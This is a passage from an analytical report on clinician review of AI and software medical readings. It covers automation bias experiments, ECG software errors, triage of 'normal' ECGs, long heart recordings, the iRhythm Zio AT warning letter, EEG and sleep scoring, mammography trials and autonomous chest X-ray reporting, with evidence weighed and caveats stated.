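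When reviewing AI drafts, these doctors corrected only about a third of the mistakes. The study had no control group that wrote replies from scratch, and doctors who write their own messages also make mistakes. The result is still directly relevant to California's AB 3030, because a doctor could review a faulty draft like these, satisfy the law, and send it to a patient unedited and without a notice that AI wrote it.

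### Reading before or after the AI

A reviewer who records an opinion before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed experiments in medicine and other fields and concluded that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. People who form a view first tend to use the AI more appropriately and make more accurate decisions.

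In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) report an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, some of whom recorded provisional findings on an X-ray before they saw the AI's. These radiologists agreed with the AI less often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They seem to have defended the answers they had already recorded.

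A reviewer who reads the data before seeing the AI's reading may therefore correct more of the AI's mistakes but also override more of its correct readings. This makes reading first less likely to help when the AI is very accurate.

Everett and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic cases with a language model that gave its opinion either before or after the clinician did. In both arrangements, the AI then wrote a summary of where the two opinions agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was small enough to be due to chance.

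The AI scored 90% on its own in this trial. A clinician who simply adopts the opinion of an AI that accurate will do well, which gives the AI-first order an advantage it would lose with a weaker system. The trial supports using a good AI in either order. It provides little evidence on which order better protects patients when the AI is wrong, because the AI's errors were too rare to affect the average much.

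The written comparison may have mattered more than the order. A clinician who reads that the AI disagrees about a diagnosis, and why, has a specific point to check. The trial did not include a version without the comparison, so the comparison's separate effect is unknown.

### Explanations, training and other safeguards

In most of these experiments, reviewers could check the readings against the raw data. The residents could see the ECG, the radiologists could see the mammogram, and the pathologists could see the tissue image. All three groups still followed some wrong readings that contradicted the data on the screen. Reviewers with access to the data can correct a wrong reading only if they examine the data independently enough to notice the conflict.

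Fewer medical students opened the relevant drug references when they prescribed with incorrect software support than when they had no support, and those who spent less time on the references made more errors. This suggests that a system could help by making checking quicker, for example by opening the stretch of tracing behind each finding. It is hard to tell from such data whether students who spent longer on the references did better because they checked or because they were more careful.

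Explanations have had small effects on whether clinicians notice mistakes. In a 2023 experiment by largely the same team as the study of withheld scores, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the screen also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI, accuracy was 9.1 points below the baseline, and the improvement of about two points could be chance. The highlights sometimes fell on areas unrelated to the disease, which could have warned a reader who knew how to interpret them. In the later experiment, withholding wrong scores recovered five of the 12 points lost, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI errors.

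The pathologists, too, saw explanations with every AI estimate, including the cells the AI had detected and example images, but still gave 38 spoiled answers. Ziadeh and Knoche found contradictory results across other fields, with information about how a model works and where it fails reducing overreliance in some studies and only adding to the workload in others. They think experts who can judge an image directly have less use for an explanation of a single reading. For image tasks, they recommend telling users what the AI can find and what it is likely to miss, since tired readers may look only at the areas it has highlighted.

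Goddard and colleagues list displays of the AI's confidence among their safeguards, provided the system updates them. The clinicians treating respiratory failure saw a score from 0 to 100 on a coloured bar from "unlikely" to "likely", and wrong scores still misled them. A confidence display can help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. The reviewer's own confidence is no better as a warning. In the 2017 ECG experiment, it bore little relation to accuracy. The pathologists felt more confident with the AI's help, and they relied on the AI more in the cases where they felt most confident with that help.

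Training is another common recommendation, and Goddard and colleagues list it too. Faulty advice still misled physicians in the Pakistan trial after 20 hours of training, but everyone in the trial was trained, so they might have done even worse without it. Measuring the effect would require a trial that randomises who receives the training. Clinicians who had used decision support before did better, which is encouraging, but they also differed from the others in age and profession.

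Evidence is mixed on whether reminding people of their responsibility helps them catch mistakes. Goddard and colleagues list emphasizing users' accountability among the measures that reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students in a flight simulator made fewer automation-bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But BrainFacts describes a hiring experiment in which telling users that the final decision was theirs did not help. A general reminder may be less effective than telling people that someone will check their accuracy. If so, auditing the readings a doctor has signed would prevent more errors than requiring the signature.

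In the same hiring experiment, users did better with ratings on several separate factors than with one overall score. Goddard and colleagues similarly list presenting information instead of a recommendation as something that may help. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, explored this distinction in simulated consultations about starting insulin and about caesarean sections. They built six versions of a decision-support tool, ranging from ones that only showed relevant information to ones that made recommendations, and gave each clinician three at random. Both the clinicians and the actors playing patients worried about what happens when the tool and the clinician disagree. The project aimed to find which versions support clinicians and which add to their stress and workload, whereas the other experiments counted errors.

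None of the experiments above compared reviewers who had to give reasons for accepting an AI reading with reviewers who did not. The trial in Pakistan weakly suggests that requiring reasons may not be enough to prevent mistakes, because its scoring covered the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and physicians who received faulty advice still lost marks. A language model can supply plausible reasons along with its wrong answer, and a reviewer may adopt both.

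### From volunteers to routine work

Ziadeh and Knoche argue that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who had little reason to check. In five of the studies they reviewed, online crowd workers did tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In two others, people with relevant training did tasks unlike their usual work. The studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own field found weaker signs of automation bias or none.

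The newer medical experiments only partly fit this. Wrong advice influenced experienced radiologists and pathologists less than their less experienced peers, and physicians less than colleagues with shorter training. But when the AI suggested a wrong category, even the most experienced radiologists chose it more than half the time, although the task was part of their regular work. Familiarity with the work seems to make reviewers usefully harder to mislead, but not reliable enough to catch most errors.

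Errors were far more common in these experiments than a clinician would normally expect. The purported AI in the mammography study was wrong on 30% of the test images, and four of the 18 message drafts were faulty. By comparison, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports that software in Swedish primary care was wrong about 89 of the 988 patients it labelled as having atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm. Doctors left 36 of those 89 errors uncorrected.

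Participants who see a mistake every few cases may become suspicious, while someone whose software has been right for weeks has much less reason to look for one. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. It adds that the tendency to miss errors is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. A short online experiment with frequent errors reproduces few of these conditions, so its participants may catch more mistakes than they would at work.

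Other differences may lead clinicians to catch more mistakes in practice than in experiments. No patient suffers if a volunteer misreads a written case, and the clinicians in the respiratory failure study received a $50 gift card for a survey of about 20 minutes. Jabbour and colleagues note that clinicians may feel greater pressure to be accurate in practice. A doctor at the bedside can also ask another question, repeat a test or wait a few hours, while a participant has only the information on the screen. The Swedish doctors corrected about 60% of the software's errors, a higher rate than that of the doctors who reviewed message drafts. This difference can't be attributed to the setting alone, because the tasks were too different. A doctor can check a rhythm label against the tracing, but may have to rely on memory to notice a wrong sentence in a draft.

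Planted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones, because researchers need mistakes that are definite enough to score. The natural errors in the respiratory failure study arose in patients whom clinicians found difficult even without AI, when 62% of treatment decisions were correct. A correction rate for one type of error may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another, and a service that wants to use the review model would need the rate for its own software and staff.

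## Heart, brain and sleep recordings in routine care

ECG machines have offered a computer's interpretation since the mid-1970s, and many hospitals keep the doctor's reading of the same tracing. These records show how often software in routine use misreads patients' ECGs, which experiments with planted errors cannot show. Some also show how the patients were treated afterwards.

### Older ECG software and the doctors who corrected it

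Paul Kligfield and two colleagues analysed 4,297 consecutive ECGs at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell, where cardiologists had been checking every computer reading for more than 25 years. Physicians revised 13.2% of the software's statements about heart rhythm, according to NewYork-Presbyterian (2005). Nearly half of the errors came from 343 patients with pacemakers, because the software often failed to recognise the devices' small, brief electrical signals. Without these patients, the revision rate was 7.8%. The software's error rate at a hospital can therefore depend heavily on which patients the hospital treats.

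The software also labelled 10% of the abnormal rhythms as normal, and review by exception would have missed all of these.

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reread 2,298 ECGs that software had labelled as atrial fibrillation and found the label wrong on 442 of them (19%), from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients, the doctor who had ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake. Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots, and 90 had unnecessary tests. Forty-three ended up with a diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes. A normal ECG at a later visit doesn't contradict that diagnosis, so it is hard to remove.

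Doctors in Swedish primary care caught a smaller share of the errors than doctors in two hospital studies. According to *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, the software was wrong in 7% of the cases it labelled as atrial fibrillation and 34% of those it labelled as atrial flutter, a related but more regular rhythm. Extra heartbeats accounted for about half of the mistakes. The doctor's interpretation was on record for 77 of the 89 wrong readings, and doctors corrected 41 of these, or 53%. If they also corrected the other 12, the share would be about 60%. Doctors corrected the error in 76% of patients in Bogun's hospital-based study, and they corrected 85% in another hospital study that the Swedish paper cites.

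Twelve of the Swedish patients wrongly started anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. The records showed no major bleeds, and five of the twelve later got a correct diagnosis at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service. In nine cases the primary care doctor asked a cardiologist about the ECG, and the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis every time. The paper suggests that skilled readers at the anticoagulation service recheck the ECGs. This would place the expert check just before a false reading leads to a long-term prescription, and experts would read far fewer ECGs than the 15,799 recorded in the region in those six months.

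Because both studies started with ECGs labelled as atrial fibrillation or flutter, they can't show how many cases the software missed.

### Whether a "normal" ECG can wait

American guidelines call for a clinician to look at the ECG of anyone with chest pain within 10 minutes of arrival at an emergency department. This is mainly to find an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack that raises the ST segment of the ECG, usually because a coronary artery is blocked. The doctor who has to look is often treating another patient. *Accuracy of machine electrocardiogram interpretation and implementation of a de-prioritization protocol* (Stanley, Sonksen and colleagues, 2025) cites research that emergency clinicians are interrupted every 4 to 10 minutes.

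Some emergency doctors have therefore asked whether tracings that software calls normal could wait until a doctor sees the patient. This would apply to about 40% of the ECGs taken at triage, the first assessment on arrival, at the hospital studied by Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues in *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department Triage*. "Otherwise normal" covers harmless variations such as a slow but regular heartbeat. Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, and Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage*, asked the same question. The teams defined a miss differently.

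| Study | "Normal" tracings | Disagreement with the software | What counted as an urgent miss | Urgent misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 | Cardiologists: 13 | An emergency doctor, shown the disputed tracing, would change triage | 1 |
| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275 | Cardiologists: 74 | A cardiologist reads STEMI, or the visit ends with a diagnosis of a heart attack or threatened heart attack | 0 |
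| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | Cardiologists: 14; emergency doctors: 23 | Emergency care changes | 3 |
| Stanley and colleagues | 153 | Both cardiologists: 9; only one: 38 | The disputed reading would need immediate review or change management | 0 |

Two of the three patients in the study by Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues went urgently to the catheterisation laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked arteries. The third went to the resuscitation area and had an angiogram (an X-ray of the coronary arteries) the next day. Three in 1,051 is about 2.9 per 1,000. This is compatible with the zero that Deutsch and colleagues found, because their confidence interval extends to four STEMIs per 1,000 normal tracings.

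A broader definition of a miss produces far more of them. *Are Computer ECG Reads Better Than Emergency Physicians?* (Smith, 2022) summarises a study in which cardiologists' final readings differed in a clinically significant way on 60 of 989 "normal" tracings (6.1%). Many of these differences may have mattered to the patient's care without being urgent. Smith doubted that the study justified skipping the doctor's immediate review.

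Stanley and colleagues counted a "normal" reading as correct if at least one of their two cardiologists agreed with it, and 94.1% met that standard. Both cardiologists agreed with only 69.3%. Which figure a hospital should use depends on how serious the disputed findings were, and the team judged that none would have changed the patient's management.

These studies also provide little evidence on what happens when patients wait. In Deutsch's hospital, an emergency doctor looked at every tracing straight away, as usual. Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues also recorded the emergency doctors' interpretations in real time, so the three patients are better seen as examples of a doctor's check helping than of software causing harm. Deutsch and colleagues did not follow patients after the visit, so if someone went home with an unrecognised heart attack and later went to another hospital, they would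 have counted that tracing as correctly normal.

Stanley's emergency department, in north-west England, stopped requiring clinicians to review ECGs that the machine had read as normal. Among patients sent on to the hospital's same-day care unit, the average time from ECG to arrival there fell from 9.9 to 3.4 hours. The team compared five days before the change with five days after it, and warns that a new computer system made the recorded times less reliable. Skipping a brief look at an ECG seems unlikely to save six and a half hours, so something else probably contributed. The team made the change to reduce interruptions but did not measure them.

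### Blocked arteries on "normal" tracings

Stephen Smith, an emergency physician at Hennepin Healthcare in Minnesota (not the Smith who summarised the study above), has published dozens of cases in which software labelled an ECG normal although the patient had a blocked coronary artery. He argues that doctors should look for signs of a heart attack caused by a blocked artery, called an occlusion myocardial infarction, instead of relying on the STEMI criteria.

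Many blocked arteries do not raise the ST segment enough to meet those criteria. According to *Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion*, the criteria detect only 44% to 72% of acute blockages. *From STEMI to occlusion MI* cites an analysis of 40,777 patients whose heart attacks did not meet the criteria. A quarter of them had a completely blocked artery when doctors eventually looked, and these patients died at nearly twice the rate of those with an open artery. A cardiologist who checks a "normal" tracing only for STEMI can therefore agree with the software and still miss a blocked artery. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not directly address these blockages.

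Jesse McLaren, Smith and colleagues reviewed seven years of emergency calls for suspected STEMI at two hospitals, Kusterbeck reports in *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion*. Of 394 patients with a diseased artery that needed immediate treatment, 16 (4%) had a first ECG that software labelled "normal" or "otherwise normal". Emergency doctors recognised a heart attack on more than a third of these tracings at the time, and those patients had their arteries reopened sooner.

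This finding is consistent with the triage studies. Few people with chest pain have a blocked artery, so a "normal" label can be right more than 99% of the time and still appear on the ECGs of 4% of patients with a blockage. The true share may be higher, because the review included only patients whom someone had already flagged as a possible emergency. *Angiographic prevalence of occlusion myocardial infarction* reports that 29.6% of confirmed blockages had a first ECG classed as normal. But that study used four coarse categories and no expert review, so the figure doesn't measure the error rate of software or cardiologists.

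Newer AI, trained to recognise blockages directly, might find some of the cases that older software misses. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* (Karim, Helseth and colleagues, 2025) tested a model called Queen of Hearts on 42 patients with proven blockages and at least one ECG that older software had called normal. The older software had labelled the first ECG normal in 37 of these patients, and the AI identified a blockage on 29 of those 37 ECGs.

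Most of the cases came from Smith's blog, and the team included a patient only if Smith himself had recognised the blockage on a "normal" ECG. The 29 of 37 therefore measures how often the AI finds signs that a leading expert can also see, and the series leaves out patients whose ECGs showed no signs that anyone could see. It also included no healthy patients, so it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the AI would raise. One member of the team works for the AI's maker.

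In an earlier validation study, the AI detected 66% of blockages, twice as many as the STEMI criteria, with a specificity of 97.7%. Suppose older software labels 10,000 triage ECGs normal and 29 of those patients need urgent heart treatment, the rate that Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues found. An AI with the validated accuracy would flag about 19 of the 29 and about 229 other patients. Doctors would look at roughly 250 tracings instead of 10,000, and about ten urgent cases would still wait. The AI might do worse on tracings that older software has labelled normal, because they probably show subtler signs.

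### AI and technicians on long heart recordings

Johnson and colleagues compared AI with technicians on recordings that lasted two weeks on average. They counted a dangerous rhythm as missed only if the reader overlooked every episode of it in the recording. By this measure, the AI missed a dangerous rhythm in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, and the technicians missed one in 44.3 of every 1,000. The table gives the share of affected patients that the AI and the technicians each found, and the share of their alarms that the expert panels confirmed.

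| Rhythm | Found by AI | Found by technicians | AI alarms confirmed | Technician alarms confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Complete heart block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |

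Complete heart block means that no signals pass from the upper to the lower chambers. The AI was better than the technicians at finding each rhythm in the table, but nearly three-quarters of its alarms for ventricular tachycardia were false. Overall, it produced one false alarm for every six recordings, while the technicians produced one for every 14. That is a little over two extra false alarms for each additional patient whose dangerous rhythm it found. Most cardiologists would probably accept this, since they can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the strip.

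The study did not test that last step, because Johnson and colleagues measured the AI's output before any physician had seen it. The technicians missed 14 times as many diagnoses as the AI in the planned main analysis, and 17 times as many in one that ignored cases where a reader mistook one dangerous rhythm for another. The paper's discussion emphasises the larger figure.

The technicians missed about 8 times as many diagnoses as the AI in recordings of one or two days, and about 18 times as many in recordings of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues think fatigue and information overload may be partly responsible. The technicians also used an older algorithm, on recordings from 2016 to 2019, and might have missed fewer diagnoses with a better one. Unlike the AI, they had the advantage of knowing each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring.

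Technicians still look at the raw signal in some services that use AI. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes a trial that screened people without symptoms. Deep-learning software from iRhythm read the recordings, and the company's technicians reviewed its candidate findings. The research team in Oxford received the reports but did not over-read them. Family doctors could choose whether to order more tests, so a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation could be based on a technician's view of stretches of the recording that the software had picked out.

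### Heart recordings that reached the reviewer late or not at all

Experts can check a recording only if they receive it. iRhythm's Zio AT patch was supposed to send suspicious episodes to a monitoring centre while the patient wore it, and to produce a report on the entire recording afterwards. Once a patch reached its transmission limit, it kept recording but stopped sending. A dangerous rhythm after that point would appear only in the final report, possibly days later.

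How much such a delay matters depends on the patient. The FDA had cleared the device for long-term monitoring of people who were not critically ill and did not need real-time alerts. But iRhythm's marketing described "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients", according to the FDA's warning letter, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023). A doctor who relied on that description could reasonably have taken several days without an alert as good news.

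The company had received complaints about the limit since at least 2019, including reports of two deaths, and devices were reaching it more often than expected. In one complaint in the FDA's inspection records, a customer wrote that the prescribing practice had not been notified immediately of the rhythms that led to a patient's death. The letter does not establish that an earlier alert would have saved either patient. iRhythm learned of both deaths in October 2021 and had 30 days to report them, but the FDA did not receive the reports until September and December 2022.

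iRhythm replied that it notified the healthcare provider when a patch was nearing the limit and offered a replacement. The FDA found only a small alert on the report, with no explanation of what it meant or what the doctor should do. For patients whose incomplete registration had made their recordings inaccessible, the company said that Medicare billing rules required the registration details. The inaccessible recordings included atrial fibrillation and slow heart rhythms that should have prompted a call to the doctor. In September 2022 iRhythm began a recall to tell doctors that monitoring could not start until registration was complete.

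The company also went back through 999,328 complaints from March 2019 to August 2022 and submitted 13 reports to the FDA as a result. The FDA thought the company should have submitted at least two more, about patches that had reached the limit before a significant rhythm occurred.

Bloomberg Law's *IRhythm Receives FDA Warning Letter After Inspection* (2023) reports that the warning letter did not directly restrict sales or require the company to withdraw the device. By September 2024 the FDA had inspected two iRhythm facilities and disagreed with the company about whether skin irritation from its Zio device should have been reported, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Irhythm Technologies Inc.'*.

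Finding either fault in the Zio AT would have required comparing the number of hours recorded with the number that arrived. An audit of the strips that reviewers received would not have revealed either one.

### Brain and sleep recordings

Experts disagree more about EEGs than about most heart rhythms, which makes it harder to tell when software is wrong. Doctors look for brief spikes in an EEG that suggest epilepsy. In *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms*, Jing and colleagues (2020) asked eight experts to judge 13,262 possible spikes. Any two of them agreed on about 72%, and some of that agreement would have happened by chance.

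*Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence* (Tveit, Aurlien and colleagues, 2023) describes SCORE-AI, a model trained on 30,493 routine EEGs. It classifies a recording as normal or as having one or more of four types of abnormality. The researchers tested it on 100 EEGs that 11 experts had each read, and on 9,785 from a single centre. The model scored a recording with a given abnormality higher than one without it 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the abnormality. This was similar to the experts' performance.

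The study excluded critically ill patients, whose EEGs can run for days and are the hardest to read in full. It tested the software without a neurologist checking its output, so it cannot show whether such checks would have improved the results.

Experts also disagree when they score sleep recordings. A scorer labels every 30 seconds of the night as wakefulness, dreaming sleep or one of three depths of other sleep, which makes 960 decisions in eight hours. *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine Inter-scorer Reliability Program* (Rosenberg and Van Hout, 2013) reported average agreement of 82.6% among more than 2,500 scorers, falling to 63% for the lightest stage. *U-Sleep* (Perslev and colleagues, 2021) describes an automatic system trained on recordings from 16 clinical studies. At a clinic that had supplied none of its training data, the system agreed with a consensus of experts as closely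 as the best human scorers did.

Small differences in scoring can still change a diagnosis. Doctors grade sleep apnoea by the number of breathing interruptions per hour of sleep, and usually diagnose it at five or more. A patient with 26 interruptions in five hours of sleep has a rate of 5.2. If the software wrongly counts an hour of quiet wakefulness as a sixth hour of sleep, the rate falls to 4.3 and the patient appears not to have the condition. A physician would have to open the recording to notice the error.

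### When the over-reader has already seen the answer

In most of these records, the person who checked the reading knew what the software had concluded.

| Source | Who looked at the raw recording | Did they know the machine's reading? |
|---|---|---|
| NewYork-Presbyterian | A cardiologist, for every ECG | Yes, they were checking it |
| Bogun and colleagues | Researchers, for ECGs labelled as atrial fibrillation | Yes, every ECG had that label |
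| Swedish primary care study | The primary care doctor, then two expert readers | Yes |
| Deutsch and colleagues | An emergency doctor, then a cardiologist | Probably |
| Stanley and colleagues | Two cardiologists, for the study | No |
| Johnson and colleagues | Technicians for whole recordings, expert panels for short strips | Technicians knew an older algorithm's reading; panels did not know the AI's labels |
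| *AMALFI* | Technicians, for the AI's candidate findings | Yes |

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may accept some of its mistakes, as residents did in the 2003 ECG experiment. Each accepted mistake is then recorded as agreement and counted as a correct reading. At NewYork-Presbyterian, a second cardiologist reviewed a tracing only if the first had disagreed with the software, so the second check could catch a wrong revision but not a software error that the first cardiologist had accepted. The Swedish researchers likewise used their third reader only for ECGs that they had already judged to be wrong.

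The revision rate therefore does not measure how accurate the software was or how many errors remained after review. Cardiologists at NewYork-Presbyterian revised 7.8% of tracings from patients without pacemakers. Assuming they made no wrong revisions, if they caught every mistake, the software was wrong on 7.8% of these tracings and no errors remained. If they caught 60% of the mistakes, the software was wrong on 13%, and 5.2% of the tracings still had a wrong rhythm statement after review.

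The triage studies suggest that the difference could be large. When the cardiologists in Stanley's study read the ECGs without the machine's interpretation, they individually agreed with a "normal" label an average of about 82% of the time. In Deutsch's study, where cardiologists entered their readings through the hospital's usual procedure, they agreed 96.7% of the time. Hiding the machine's answer may explain only part of the gap, because the two hospitals used different ECG machines and their cardiologists may have defined "abnormal" differently. To measure that part, a hospital would have to give the same tracings to two comparable groups of cardiologists and show only one group the machine's reading.

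## Scans that AI reports without a human reader

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. About 97% of these are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that makes AI for reading them. AI can replace one of the two readers, so that one radiologist still reads each scan. It can also sort scans by risk, so that one radiologist reads the low-risk scans and two read the rest. In autonomous reporting, AI reports the low-risk scans without any radiologist opening them.

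The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial tested AI as a replacement for one reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Radiologists also read the same mammograms, so no woman depended on the AI alone. Fredrik Strand, the senior researcher, told AuntMinnie in 2023 that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also pools this trial with two others, but advises against using the pooled figure because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

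### One reader for low-risk mammograms

The largest randomised test of sorting scans by risk is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

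*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

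| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

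The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, but it doesn't establish a reduction because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the results as "fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

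AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. If chance doesn't explain the gap, most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have helped many of these women. But some might never have caused harm, particularly among the 23 extra in situ cancers, which had not spread into surrounding tissue.

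In MASAI, radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group, about 1.15 per woman compared with 2.07 in the other group. The reduction came from second readings, because every mammogram still had at least one human reader. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving low-risk scans a single reader, which many Swedish regions have started to do. It cannot show how many cancers a programme would miss if no human read those scans.

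### Diabetic eye screening

IDx-DR, the retinal screening software that the FDA authorised in 2018, was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. It is for adults with diabetes who haven't been diagnosed with retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels in the retina. A primary care clinic photographs the patient's retinas. If the software finds more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, they should repeat the test in a year.

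In the trial that supported the authorisation, the software could read the photographs of about 96% of participants. It detected about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it.

Missing about one case in eight may be acceptable because retinopathy usually develops slowly and the next yearly test offers another chance to find it. Many people with diabetes also skip their eye examinations. In ACCESS, a US trial published in 2024, every young person offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination. For someone who would not have seen a specialist, an imperfect test is probably better than none. This argument is weaker for breast screening, where two radiologists would otherwise read the scan.

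### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a European CE mark in 2022 for reporting adult chest X-rays on its own. It issues a report only when it finds no abnormality, and all other X-rays go to a radiologist. The medical imaging company Sectra now owns Oxipit, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. Sectra says in *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* that ChestLink can detect 75 kinds of finding.

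Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* says the software must be "highly confident" to report an X-ray on its own, but gives no numerical threshold. An X-ray that raises the slightest suspicion goes to a radiologist. The company restricts autonomous reports to normal X-rays partly because radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities and because radiologists know the patient's history, while the software has only the image.

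Oxipit estimates that ChestLink can automate up to 30% of a day's chest X-rays. Its *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* gives a figure of 26% for a polyclinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, that examines employees, drivers and travellers. Hospitals with more sick patients can automate a smaller share. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a UK study, presented at a conference in 2024, of 82,761 X-rays from inpatients and outpatients. ChestLink cleared 9,821 (26.5%) of the 37,048 X-rays that clinicians had called normal, or about 12% of all the X-rays in the study.

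The software also cleared 426 X-rays on which clinicians had reported an abnormality, and the researchers considered the abnormality clinically significant in 15 of them. This is about 1.5 significant misses for every 1,000 X-rays cleared. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the researchers compared ChestLink with the original reports, which could contain mistakes, and used another program to sort those reports into normal and abnormal.

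In an earlier Finnish study of primary care patients, ChestLink could remove 36.4% of the normal X-rays. Oxipit reports that it missed no lung masses, collapsed lungs or large areas of pneumonia. But it missed some small collections of fluid and faint shadows, and the researchers noted that radiologists often disagree about such shadows.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of several programs and concluded that the programs were ready for clinical practice. Its counts, many of them reconstructed from published accuracy figures, show why a low miss rate should be interpreted carefully.

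| Setting | Share of all X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa centres, United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 749 of 936,252 (0.08%) | 3.8% |
| Several sites, India | 99.8% | 1,011 of 1,010,825 (0.1%) | 33% |
| Health screening, South Korea | 42.9% | 18 of 2,526 (0.7%) | 2.8% |
| Hospitals, Denmark (ChestLink) | 8.5% | 10 of 130 (7.7%) | 0.9% |

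The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but 99.9% of the X-rays it cleared were normal because only 0.3% of X-rays were abnormal. In Denmark, ChestLink missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal X-rays, yet one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal because 72% of the patients had an abnormality. A buyer who sees only the error rate among cleared scans could choose the Indian software and miss far more disease.

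The review's conclusion depends heavily on a Moscow study of 575,549 X-rays, the only large one done under real-world conditions. The same researcher was first author of both the study and the review. The software cleared 54.8% of the X-rays and missed 290 abnormal ones, for a reported sensitivity of 99.9%. But the counts include no false alarms and imply that 45% of the people screened had an abnormal X-ray, while the usual range given in the review is 1% to 20%. The researchers may have counted as abnormal every X-ray that the software did not clear. If 5% were abnormal, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of about 99%.

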